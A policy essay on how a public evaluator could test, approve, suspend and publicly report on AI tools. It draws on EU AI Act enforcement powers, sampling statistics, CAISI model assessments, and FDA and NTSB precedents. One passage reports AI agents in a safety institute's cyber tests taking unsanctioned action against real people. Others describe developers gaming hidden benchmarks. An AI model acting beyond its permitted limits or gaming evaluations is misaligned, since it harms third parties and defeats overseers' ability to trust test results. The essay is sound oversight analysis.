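The EU AI Act gives the Commission a legal right to much of what developers otherwise share voluntarily. The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

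Under Article 90, a panel of scientific experts outside the Commission can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Members serve renewable 24-month terms, and most are academics, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

The European Commission can demand the documents that the EU AI Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. According to the Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

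If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a risk, even if it doesn't suspect the developer of breaking a rule.

The Act mentions only programming interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies what those means can include. Evaluators can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the systems that host it, the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company cannot read the test questions and adjust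 the model to them.

Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had asked the Commission to state that these powers cover versions without safeguards. The final regulation doesn't include that statement, but its clause on employee access probably covers such versions if the developer's staff use them.

The Commission's power over a model that is still in testing is much less clear, because the Act exempts research. Lawyers say the exemption covers the summer's incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand employee-level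 access to a model on sale but not to a more capable one that the same company was still testing.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, whether the Commission has appointed them before, and what contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests. The developer can object to an appointment, and the Commission can end one if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence.

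The draft that Uuk reviewed in April required no such declarations. The final test is still looser than the European Medicines Agency's. The Commission only has to take an expert's ties "into account", while the agency restricts experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years. Some flexibility is sensible while so few people can do the work, and Uuk proposed letting people move straight from developers into evaluation until August 2028.

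The regulation has no rule on later jobs for the experts who evaluate a company's model, and this omission is harder to defend. By contrast, outside advisers whom a company hires to read the Commission's confidential file on its case must report any job they take with the company during the next three years.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The summer's incidents soon became the Office's main test. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered some documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Office's first round of questions to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how they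 monitor the use of their models.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). According to Stanciuc, by 6 December it was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. There was no public sign yet of an evaluation, an order or a fine.

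That pace isn't unusual. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission opened cases within months of starting to enforce its law on large online platforms, but fined nobody in the first year. The platform team had more staff, though, and the right to inspect a model's weights is of little use to an office without enough people who know what to look for. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 people worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

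### Why an approval has to name a version

A police evaluator would spend much of its time setting conditions on particular uses, and the EU's approach is a less useful guide to that work. The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI apply to developers and their models, whereas Relins and Birks want a decision on each application. The EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems will cover some police uses, but only from December 2027, and for most of those uses the provider will assess its own product.

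An approval that named only a product, such as "Copilot for case summaries", would mean very little. The product's behaviour depends on the underlying model, the instructions that the vendor and the force have added, the records it can search and its settings, any of which can change without a change of name.

A usable approval would be more specific. It might allow a model version from a particular date, with a particular set of instructions, to summarise adult safeguarding files of up to 200 pages for routing. The force would have to keep logs, and supervisors would have to open the original file before making any decision about risk.

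Vendors regularly retire old versions of the models they host, so a force could lose the approved version at a few months' notice. To prevent this, the evaluator could require the vendor to keep that version running until the evaluator has tested its replacement. Forces would need to write the same requirement into their contracts before signing, while they still have some bargaining power.

Some changes to an AI system don't justify repeating the whole evaluation. US law lets the maker of a medical device agree with the FDA in advance on certain software changes and how it will test them, then make those changes without a new application. An AI evaluator could similarly let a vendor correct the layout of a summary after giving notice, but require new tests for a new model, new instructions or a new type of file. The vendor shouldn't decide alone which changes are minor, because it has an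 interest in calling them all minor.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the evaluator decides that a tool may leave a vital detail out of fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no failures in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tool that fails at rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent cases without a failure. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of about 3/n. If a tool handles 3,000 cases without a failure, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

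An expert has to read each original file to know what the summary left out. At 20 minutes a case, 3,000 cases take 1,000 hours, or two and a half weeks for a team of ten. With even one failure, the test would need about 4,700 cases, and nearly 1,600 hours of reading, to support the same conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the tool will be used on. Thirty slightly different versions of each of 100 files would be much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate files, because a model will probably make the same mistake on similar files. Reviewers also miss some omissions, and if they notice only nine in ten, the evaluator needs about 3,300 cases.

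The whole evaluation may have to be repeated when a model changes. With four updates a year, evaluating one tool on one task would take 4,000 hours of reading, or about two and a half full-time jobs. Planting known details in the test files would save time but would catch only the kinds of omission the evaluator had thought of. The evaluator could also run the old and new versions on the same files and have experts read only those where the summaries differed in substance. This seems the safer way to save time, since an unchanged summary is as good as it was before, although someone still has to judge which differences matter.

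### Approving a bad tool and blocking a good one

An evaluator can approve a bad tool or block a good one. The table shows how often tools with different failure rates would pass a test that allowed no failures in 3,000 cases.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

The test is good at stopping bad tools, but it would also block a tool that fails a third as often as the standard allows nearly two-thirds of the time. A larger test would be fairer, but checking 10,000 cases would take over 3,300 hours. If the evaluator allowed up to four failures in those cases, a tool that failed 1 time in 1,000 would pass about 3% of the time, and one that failed 1 time in 3,000 would pass about 76% of the time.

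The right balance between the two errors depends on the use. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a tool is bad, refusing it makes sense only if a bad tool would do more than nine times as much harm as a good one would do good. That is easy to believe of a tool that helps supervisors decide whether to escalate a child's case, but harder to believe of one that sends files to the right team.

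Critics have long argued that drug regulators are too cautious, because an approved drug that kills people causes a scandal, while few people notice the patients who died waiting for a good one. An evaluator of police tools might feel more pressure to be lenient. Ministers and chief officers will know how many hours a blocked tool was supposed to save, but a line missing from a summary may never be noticed.

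The power to set conditions makes this choice easier, because the evaluator can approve a tool for a trial. Two forces could use it for six months while their officers kept reading every original file and recorded any important omission from the summaries. Evaluators would check a sample of the officers' work. Since the officers would have read the files anyway, the evaluator would get its 3,000 cases with little extra work, and nobody would have to rely on an unproven summary. The forces would save hardly any time during the trial, so they might need funding to take part.

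### Suspending a model and fining its developer

*Article 93* lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recall as an option "in extreme cases".

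The Commission can also take emergency measures before it opens formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight suggests a breach. Uuk called it arbitrary to allow these measures only before proceedings, but the final regulation kept the limit.

A recall would take a model away from everyone, including people who were using it safely. A police evaluator would need a narrower power, such as stopping supervisors from using summaries to decide whether to escalate a case while letting staff continue using them to route files. Forces would also have to keep a working manual procedure, because the evaluator might hesitate to suspend a dangerous tool if nobody could do the work without it.

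Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9bn for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For a developer with a turnover of €100m, the maximum fine would be €15m, or 15% of turnover. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as breaking the rules, so a company can't limit its penalty by keeping the evaluators out. But a rich developer might still delay, accepting a single fine as the cost of keeping a profitable model on sale for another six months. Periodic penalty payments could deter this because they grow for as long as a company refuses to comply. Uuk noted that the Act and the draft regulation both mentioned these payments but didn't specify when or how the Commission could impose them.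 The final regulation doesn't specify this either.

Fines would be less useful against police forces, because the money would come out of a public service's budget. Suspending the tool would affect a force more directly, and making its chief officer explain a breach in public would at least hold the person responsible to account.

### Washington, Beijing and the accident investigators

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could force a model off the market without a law on AI evaluation. President Trump signed an executive order that month calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Export controls normally restrict what foreigners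 can obtain, but *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models for all customers. The models returned on 1 July. In October an analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice.

The government acted quickly, which matters in an emergency, but it published no standard that the models had failed or would have to meet, so other developers couldn't tell what to avoid. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had fixed something in those 19 days or the government had changed its mind. They also couldn't rule out retaliation, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. An evaluator can keep the details of a dangerous test secret and still publish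 what the test measures, what counts as failing and how a company can appeal.

China does publish criteria. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A technical standard issued that year required companies to test their models on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

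However, political officials decide what is acceptable. The standard's first category of risk is content that violates "core socialist values", and the Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party. A model that reliably left bruising out of safeguarding summaries could pass, while one that summarised them perfectly but spoke frankly about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would be likely to fail. Better statistics wouldn't fix this, because the evaluator answers to a party that wants to control what the models say. The rules cover services for the public, so they probably wouldn't apply to a summary tool that police used only internally.

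The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the regulators and companies it investigates. After a plane crash, it can demand records and examine wreckage, but it can't ground aircraft, write rules or fine airlines. It makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has 90 days to respond to those it receives. The board says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

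Regulators can take many years to adopt a safety recommendation. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing all 230 people on board. That December the NTSB recommended that the FAA require changes to keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks, but the FAA didn't issue the rule until 2008. In that time, an AI developer would have released dozens of new versions of a model that an evaluator had warned about.

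The NTSB also gets much of its influence from the kind of event it investigates. The public can see a crash, investigators can usually agree on what happened, and an airline that ignored a warning would face terrible publicity after the next crash. Omissions from safeguarding files are scattered and mostly invisible, so an evaluator that could only recommend changes to a summary tool would have much less public pressure behind it.

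### Whether enforcement makes companies less candid

The main argument against making one body both tester and enforcer is that companies would tell it less. Developers give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards partly because CAISI can't punish them for what it finds. If any disclosure could lead to a fine, lawyers would vet each answer and engineers might avoid writing down their doubts.

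Aviation offers some support for separating the collection of safety information from enforcement. In 1975 the FAA set up a programme for pilots to report mistakes and near misses, but pilots were wary of admitting these to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports and began removing names before sharing what it learned. The programme has since received well over a million reports.

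But voluntary disclosure is least reliable when a company has the most to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. An evaluator that relies on goodwill can't know what a company has left out, but a legal duty to answer makes omissions risky for the company.

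The pilots' programme didn't weaken enforcement much either. It protects people who promptly report honest mistakes, but it doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA kept its power to punish violations it discovered in other ways. The NTSB can subpoena evidence, but US law also protects companies by barring anyone from using its reports in a lawsuit over the accident, so they have less reason to fight its conclusions.

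An AI evaluator could borrow from both. It would have a legal right to access models and documents, and one team would run the tests while another decided on suspensions and fines. The testers would have to give the enforcement team any evidence of serious danger or deception, but could keep reports of minor failures confidential. This arrangement fits within the single institution Relins and Birks want, though companies might trust it more if the enforcement team worked for a separate agency.

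Developers would also need a reason to report problems early. Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine, but it doesn't guarantee a lower fine for prompt reporting. A clear reduction would help. The same principle should apply inside police forces. An officer who reports that a tool left bruising out of a summary shouldn't be disciplined for having relied on it, but a force that knew about the omission and didn't report it should lose permission to use the tool.

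## Transparency: letting outsiders check the evaluator

An evaluator with the power to suspend a tool can make mistakes that few outsiders would notice. Pooling expertise in the evaluator makes this harder to fix, because it leaves fewer outside specialists who could check its work. A chief constable who receives a long report on a summary tool can read the conclusion but probably can't tell whether the test was any good.

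Buyers of private AI evaluations already struggle to judge evaluators. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, admits that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, has to help every client work out what "good" means for its system. Both have services to sell, but these admissions reflect poorly on their own industry. If an evaluator and its client agree on the criteria in private, an outsider who sees only a pass can't tell what standard the product met. The same would be true of a public body that didn't publish its criteria.

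### What a checkable report contains

An outsider checking an evaluation needs enough detail to repeat it, or at least to see where it could have gone wrong. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, shows how much an evaluator can disclose.

| What a reader needs | Why it matters | What CAISI disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | One name can cover versions that behave differently | It ran a compressed version on its own servers, not Z.ai's service |
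| Tasks | The test may not measure what its title suggests | A description of each benchmark, but not the private questions |
| Tools and effort | Better software or more time raises scores | The agent software and spending limits, such as 300 messages per hacking task |
| Scoring rules | Partial credit can change a ranking | What counts as success on each benchmark |
| Uncertainty | A small gap may be chance | Error margins on nearly every capability score |
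| Access limits | Safeguards can hide abilities | It tested the US models' capabilities with some safeguards switched off |
| Reasoning from result to decision | People can accept a measurement and reject the verdict | Overall assessments, but CAISI had no decision to make |

Small details of a test's setup can change the scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A critic who repeated those tests without the prompt might have accused CAISI of inflating the model's scores. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks, which is an easy way to confirm that it had set up the model properly.

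Sample sizes help readers judge how reliable a result is. CAISI's test of cyber safeguards used 30 malicious requests. If a model refused all 30, its true rate of complying with such requests could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In separate guidance, NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, because the same raw scores can support different conclusions.

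A police evaluator would have to publish more of its reasoning than CAISI does, because it would be making decisions. If it tolerated one serious omission in 1,000 summaries, it would need to explain why it hadn't chosen one in 10,000 and who would bear the risk, since readers who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about that decision.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

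CAISI's figure comes from item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who have answered different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A computer finds the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI then converts ability into points, so that each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve 90% of the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 39% of the time.

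Brand and Lambert (2026) argued in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three of the nine benchmarks explained the large difference. CAISI had run DeepSeek V4 on only some of the tasks in a set of hacking challenges and estimated the full score statistically. PortBench, a programming test, is private. CAISI hadn't used the official scoring method for ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

Anyone can check the argument against CAISI's own results, for example by comparing DeepSeek V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 999 points.

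| Simple average of CAISI's scores | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three disputed benchmarks | 41% | 56% |
| Other six benchmarks | 88% | 87% |

Brand and Lambert were right about where the gap came from, and CAISI's weighting increases the influence of the three disputed benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas. The hacking and reasoning tests are each the only one listed in their area, and PortBench is one of two in software engineering. By that rule, the three disputed benchmarks carry half the weight although they are a third of the tests.

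The eight-month estimate may still be right. Both models scored 90% or more on four of the other six benchmarks, so those four can hardly separate them. DeepSeek may also have trained its model on questions like the public ones. We would expect a gap mainly on hidden or unusual tests if it had, but also if CAISI's tests happened to suit American models. Outsiders would need to examine PortBench to decide between these explanations.

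Brand and Lambert also objected that CAISI ran the models in simple agent software instead of the specialised tools that developers train them to use. They cited an index from the research group Epoch AI that put the gap at three to seven months, but thought it had the same weakness. Nearly all their other evidence, including the incomplete hacking test and the unusual scoring, came from CAISI's own disclosures. If CAISI had disclosed less, its report would have been harder to criticise, and its eight-month figure would have looked more reliable than it was.

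CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. That is the right defence against choosing tests to suit a conclusion, but readers have to trust that CAISI did so. An evaluator could prove that it chose its tests beforehand by publishing a dated test plan in advance.

The software developer Hartford attacked an earlier CAISI report, on DeepSeek's 2025 models, more bluntly, calling it "a political hit piece disguised as science" and arguing that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. Readers can check the claim about evidence against the report, but to settle the charge about motive they would need to know which models CAISI tests and which results it withholds. The question of motive is fair because CAISI has released assessments only of Chinese models since officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing reviews. Its mandate, according to NIST's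 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes ensuring American dominance of international standards.

A public register of every evaluation would help outsiders check the evaluator. Fathom points to clinical trials, where researchers register a study and its protocol. An AI evaluator could list each test when it begins, even if it had to leave out the model's name until release. Outsiders could then count the evaluations that never led to a report.

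### When evaluators disagree

Evaluators can get different results from the same model and the same test. CAISI's July report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. The difference is nearly three times the standard error in CAISI's report, and neither document explains it.

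The difference between GLM-5.2's scores did not affect the ranking, because Kimi K3 scored 32%. But a regulator that restricted any model scoring above 23% would have reached opposite decisions about GLM-5.2 in the same month. An evaluator that plans to use a cut-off should therefore publish how much its scores vary when it repeats the whole procedure, including the setup.

UK AISI and CAISI were open about other weaknesses in their evaluation. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, so they estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave the estimate a wider error margin. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best models succeeded in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had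 no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

The international network of AI safety institutes has tried to study such problems. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* identifies three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, beginning with a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The pilot's organisers reported that small differences in method could affect the results.

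The July 2025 exercise, on AI agents, brought together bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. The United States didn't take part. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the exercise was mainly meant to find problems with the testing methods, not to rank models. In the part on data leaks and fraud, participants used AI models to judge whether agents had behaved safely, then had people judge the agents' behaviour and measured how often the two disagreed.

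The human markers could refer to the AI judge's verdicts, which probably made them agree with it more often than they would have on their own. A police evaluator that used AI to mark 3,000 summaries would face the same problem. It should have people mark a sample without seeing the AI's marks, and publish how often they disagreed with the AI. Otherwise an outsider couldn't tell whether a low failure rate reflected a good summary tool or a judge that missed the same details as the tool.

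*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no later published exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has since produced written guidance, including *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its members agree that evaluators should test complete AI systems as well as the models inside them, but the AI Security Institute says how to do so is an open question. This is a serious gap for police tools, whose output depends on much besides the model.

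### Secrecy, and what each remedy costs

An evaluator can't publish everything, because developers can train a model on published test questions, attackers can use a detailed account of a weakness, and vendors have legitimate trade secrets.

Holding back some of the test questions prevents developers from training their models on them. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, whose questions Z.ai hadn't seen, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. That comparison would have been less convincing on a public test.

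Scores can still leak information about hidden questions. Suppose a hidden test has 400 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set will probably score about 58%, and by keeping only that set, the developer will appear to have made progress. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, covers countermeasures such as the Ladder algorithm, which reveals a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. This gives honest developers less feedback. Keeping the questions hidden also prevents outsiders from judging them, so the evaluator should publish a few examples and release each full set when it retires it.

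Delaying publication gives a vendor time to fix a weakness before attackers learn about it. Software security researchers often allow 90 days. But a delay also leaves people relying on the tool without warning, and officials may let it grow, as happened with the biased face-matching results. A fixed deadline would limit the delay. An evaluator can publish some findings immediately by leaving out the dangerous part. CAISI's biology test, for example, measures how often a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, and the report gives the scores without the questions.

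Tiered reports extend that approach. A police evaluator could publish the model version, method, scores and reasons for its decision. Researchers who signed an agreement could examine test files and transcripts, and only people with security clearance could read working attack instructions or details of unreleased models. The evaluator would need staff to sort and redact the material, and would be tempted to put embarrassing findings in a restricted tier. Vendors should have to justify each redaction they request, but they shouldn't make the final decision. Otherwise, the public body would face the same disputes over publication that arise with embedded evaluators.

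Software might reduce the need for some restrictions. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools that let people analyse data without receiving a copy. Such tools might let a university run its own checks on a hidden test set, though it would still have to trust that it was analysing the right data.

Outside reviewers with security clearance can examine whatever remains secret. Britain has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who can see classified material and whose reports go before Parliament. A similar reviewer for AI could confirm that a secret test measured a real danger. But vetting can take months and excludes many foreign specialists, and the public would still have to trust one person's account.

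A second evaluator can check whether an evaluation was done carefully by repeating part of it. Reading 300 of the 3,000 summaries in a test would take about 100 hours. If the first evaluator had overlooked a serious omission in 1% of the summaries, the second would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming it caught every omission it read. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance would fall to 26%. Repeating a tenth of the work is therefore a good way to catch a careless evaluator, but not to confirm that a tool meets a very strict standard.

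Auditors who report to a legislature, such as Britain's National Audit Office, could check things that published reports don't reveal, such as whether any evaluations went unpublished, how long different vendors waited, and whether the evaluator followed its own methods. But they usually begin work after the decision, and they would have to hire AI specialists from the same small pool as the evaluator.

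Auditors would be most useful when the evaluator itself had made a mistake. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute deserves credit for disclosing this, but it also chose what to include. An auditor with access to the logs could tell Parliament whether the account was complete.

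### The unpublished American framework

The US government has gone further than withholding individual results by keeping secret the rules for its voluntary testing of advanced models before release. It finished the rules by the 1 August 2026 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Officials discussed the rules with several technology companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish them.

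The public doesn't know which models the framework covers, what thresholds it sets, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models, according to Fortune (2026). Under President Trump's June order, the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using benchmarks that may be classified.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. Ten days later the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that limited resources would delay its response beyond 20 days, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had.

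The government then sent 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that these records total 60 pages. The framework takes up seven pages, and another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners may use a model before its release. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

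The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists. It may well be right about some of this information. An exact list of hacking tests would help a developer prepare for them, and spies could use the partners' names to work out where to find an unreleased model.

Suppose the government clears one company's model within a week and takes a month to review a rival's. Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the rival's model was more dangerous, its testers were more thorough, or the first company had better political connections. They also can't check whether the tests measure the right danger, or whether a company left off the list of trusted partners deserved to be on it. Even the draft executive order from May, which the government identifies as the record covering its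 legal authority, remains secret.

Companies that have read the framework also have an advantage over those that haven't, because a small developer can't prepare for a threshold it doesn't know. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that security might justify withholding some portions (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). This compromise seems right, because publishing the rules doesn't require publishing the test questions.

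### What the FDA publishes

The FDA also evaluates products whose makers have trade secrets, but it discloses far more. Within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish the documents behind the decision, with the trade secrets removed. These include separate reviews by medical and statistical staff, so readers can see where they disagreed. For some difficult decisions, the FDA also asks a committee of outside experts to meet in public. It posts briefing papers beforehand, the public can speak, and the experts vote, although the FDA doesn't have to follow their advice.

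Publishing these reviews has helped outsiders correct the medical literature. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles about them. The FDA had judged about half the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones appeared positive, because researchers had left most of the rest unpublished or presented them as successes. Doctors who read only the journals would have thought the drugs worked better than they did.

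For a long time the FDA was much less open about drugs it had turned down. In 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 of its rejection letters with the companies' announcements, which included only 14% of the statements in the letters. The FDA began publishing large numbers of these letters in 2025. If a police evaluator published only its approvals, forces would have to rely on vendors to learn about refusals.

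An agency can ignore its advisers even when their advice is public. In November 2020 the FDA's advisers considered whether one trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three of the advisers resigned. But the disagreement was public, so doctors and insurers could form their own view. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024. A published dissent about a summary tool could similarly give a cautious police force a reason not to buy it.

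These cases show that publication helps other people make better decisions, but there is less evidence that it improves the evaluator's own. One of the better studies, by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, compares the discussions of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee before and after 1993, when members learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public after a delay. Less experienced members then came better prepared, but they also became more inclined to conform. The researchers concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity. Setting interest rates isn't much like testing software, but junior staff may face similar pressure to agree with senior colleagues.

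Publishing test results can also change what vendors do. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the original study hadn't named had error rates of 31% and 23% for that group. The named companies weren't chosen at random and might have improved anyway, but the size of the change suggests that public embarrassment helped.

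For a police evaluator, this evidence supports publishing signed reviews, including any dissents, for refusals as well as approvals. It gives weaker support to publishing every internal discussion, because a junior tester may be more willing to challenge a senior colleague's method in private.
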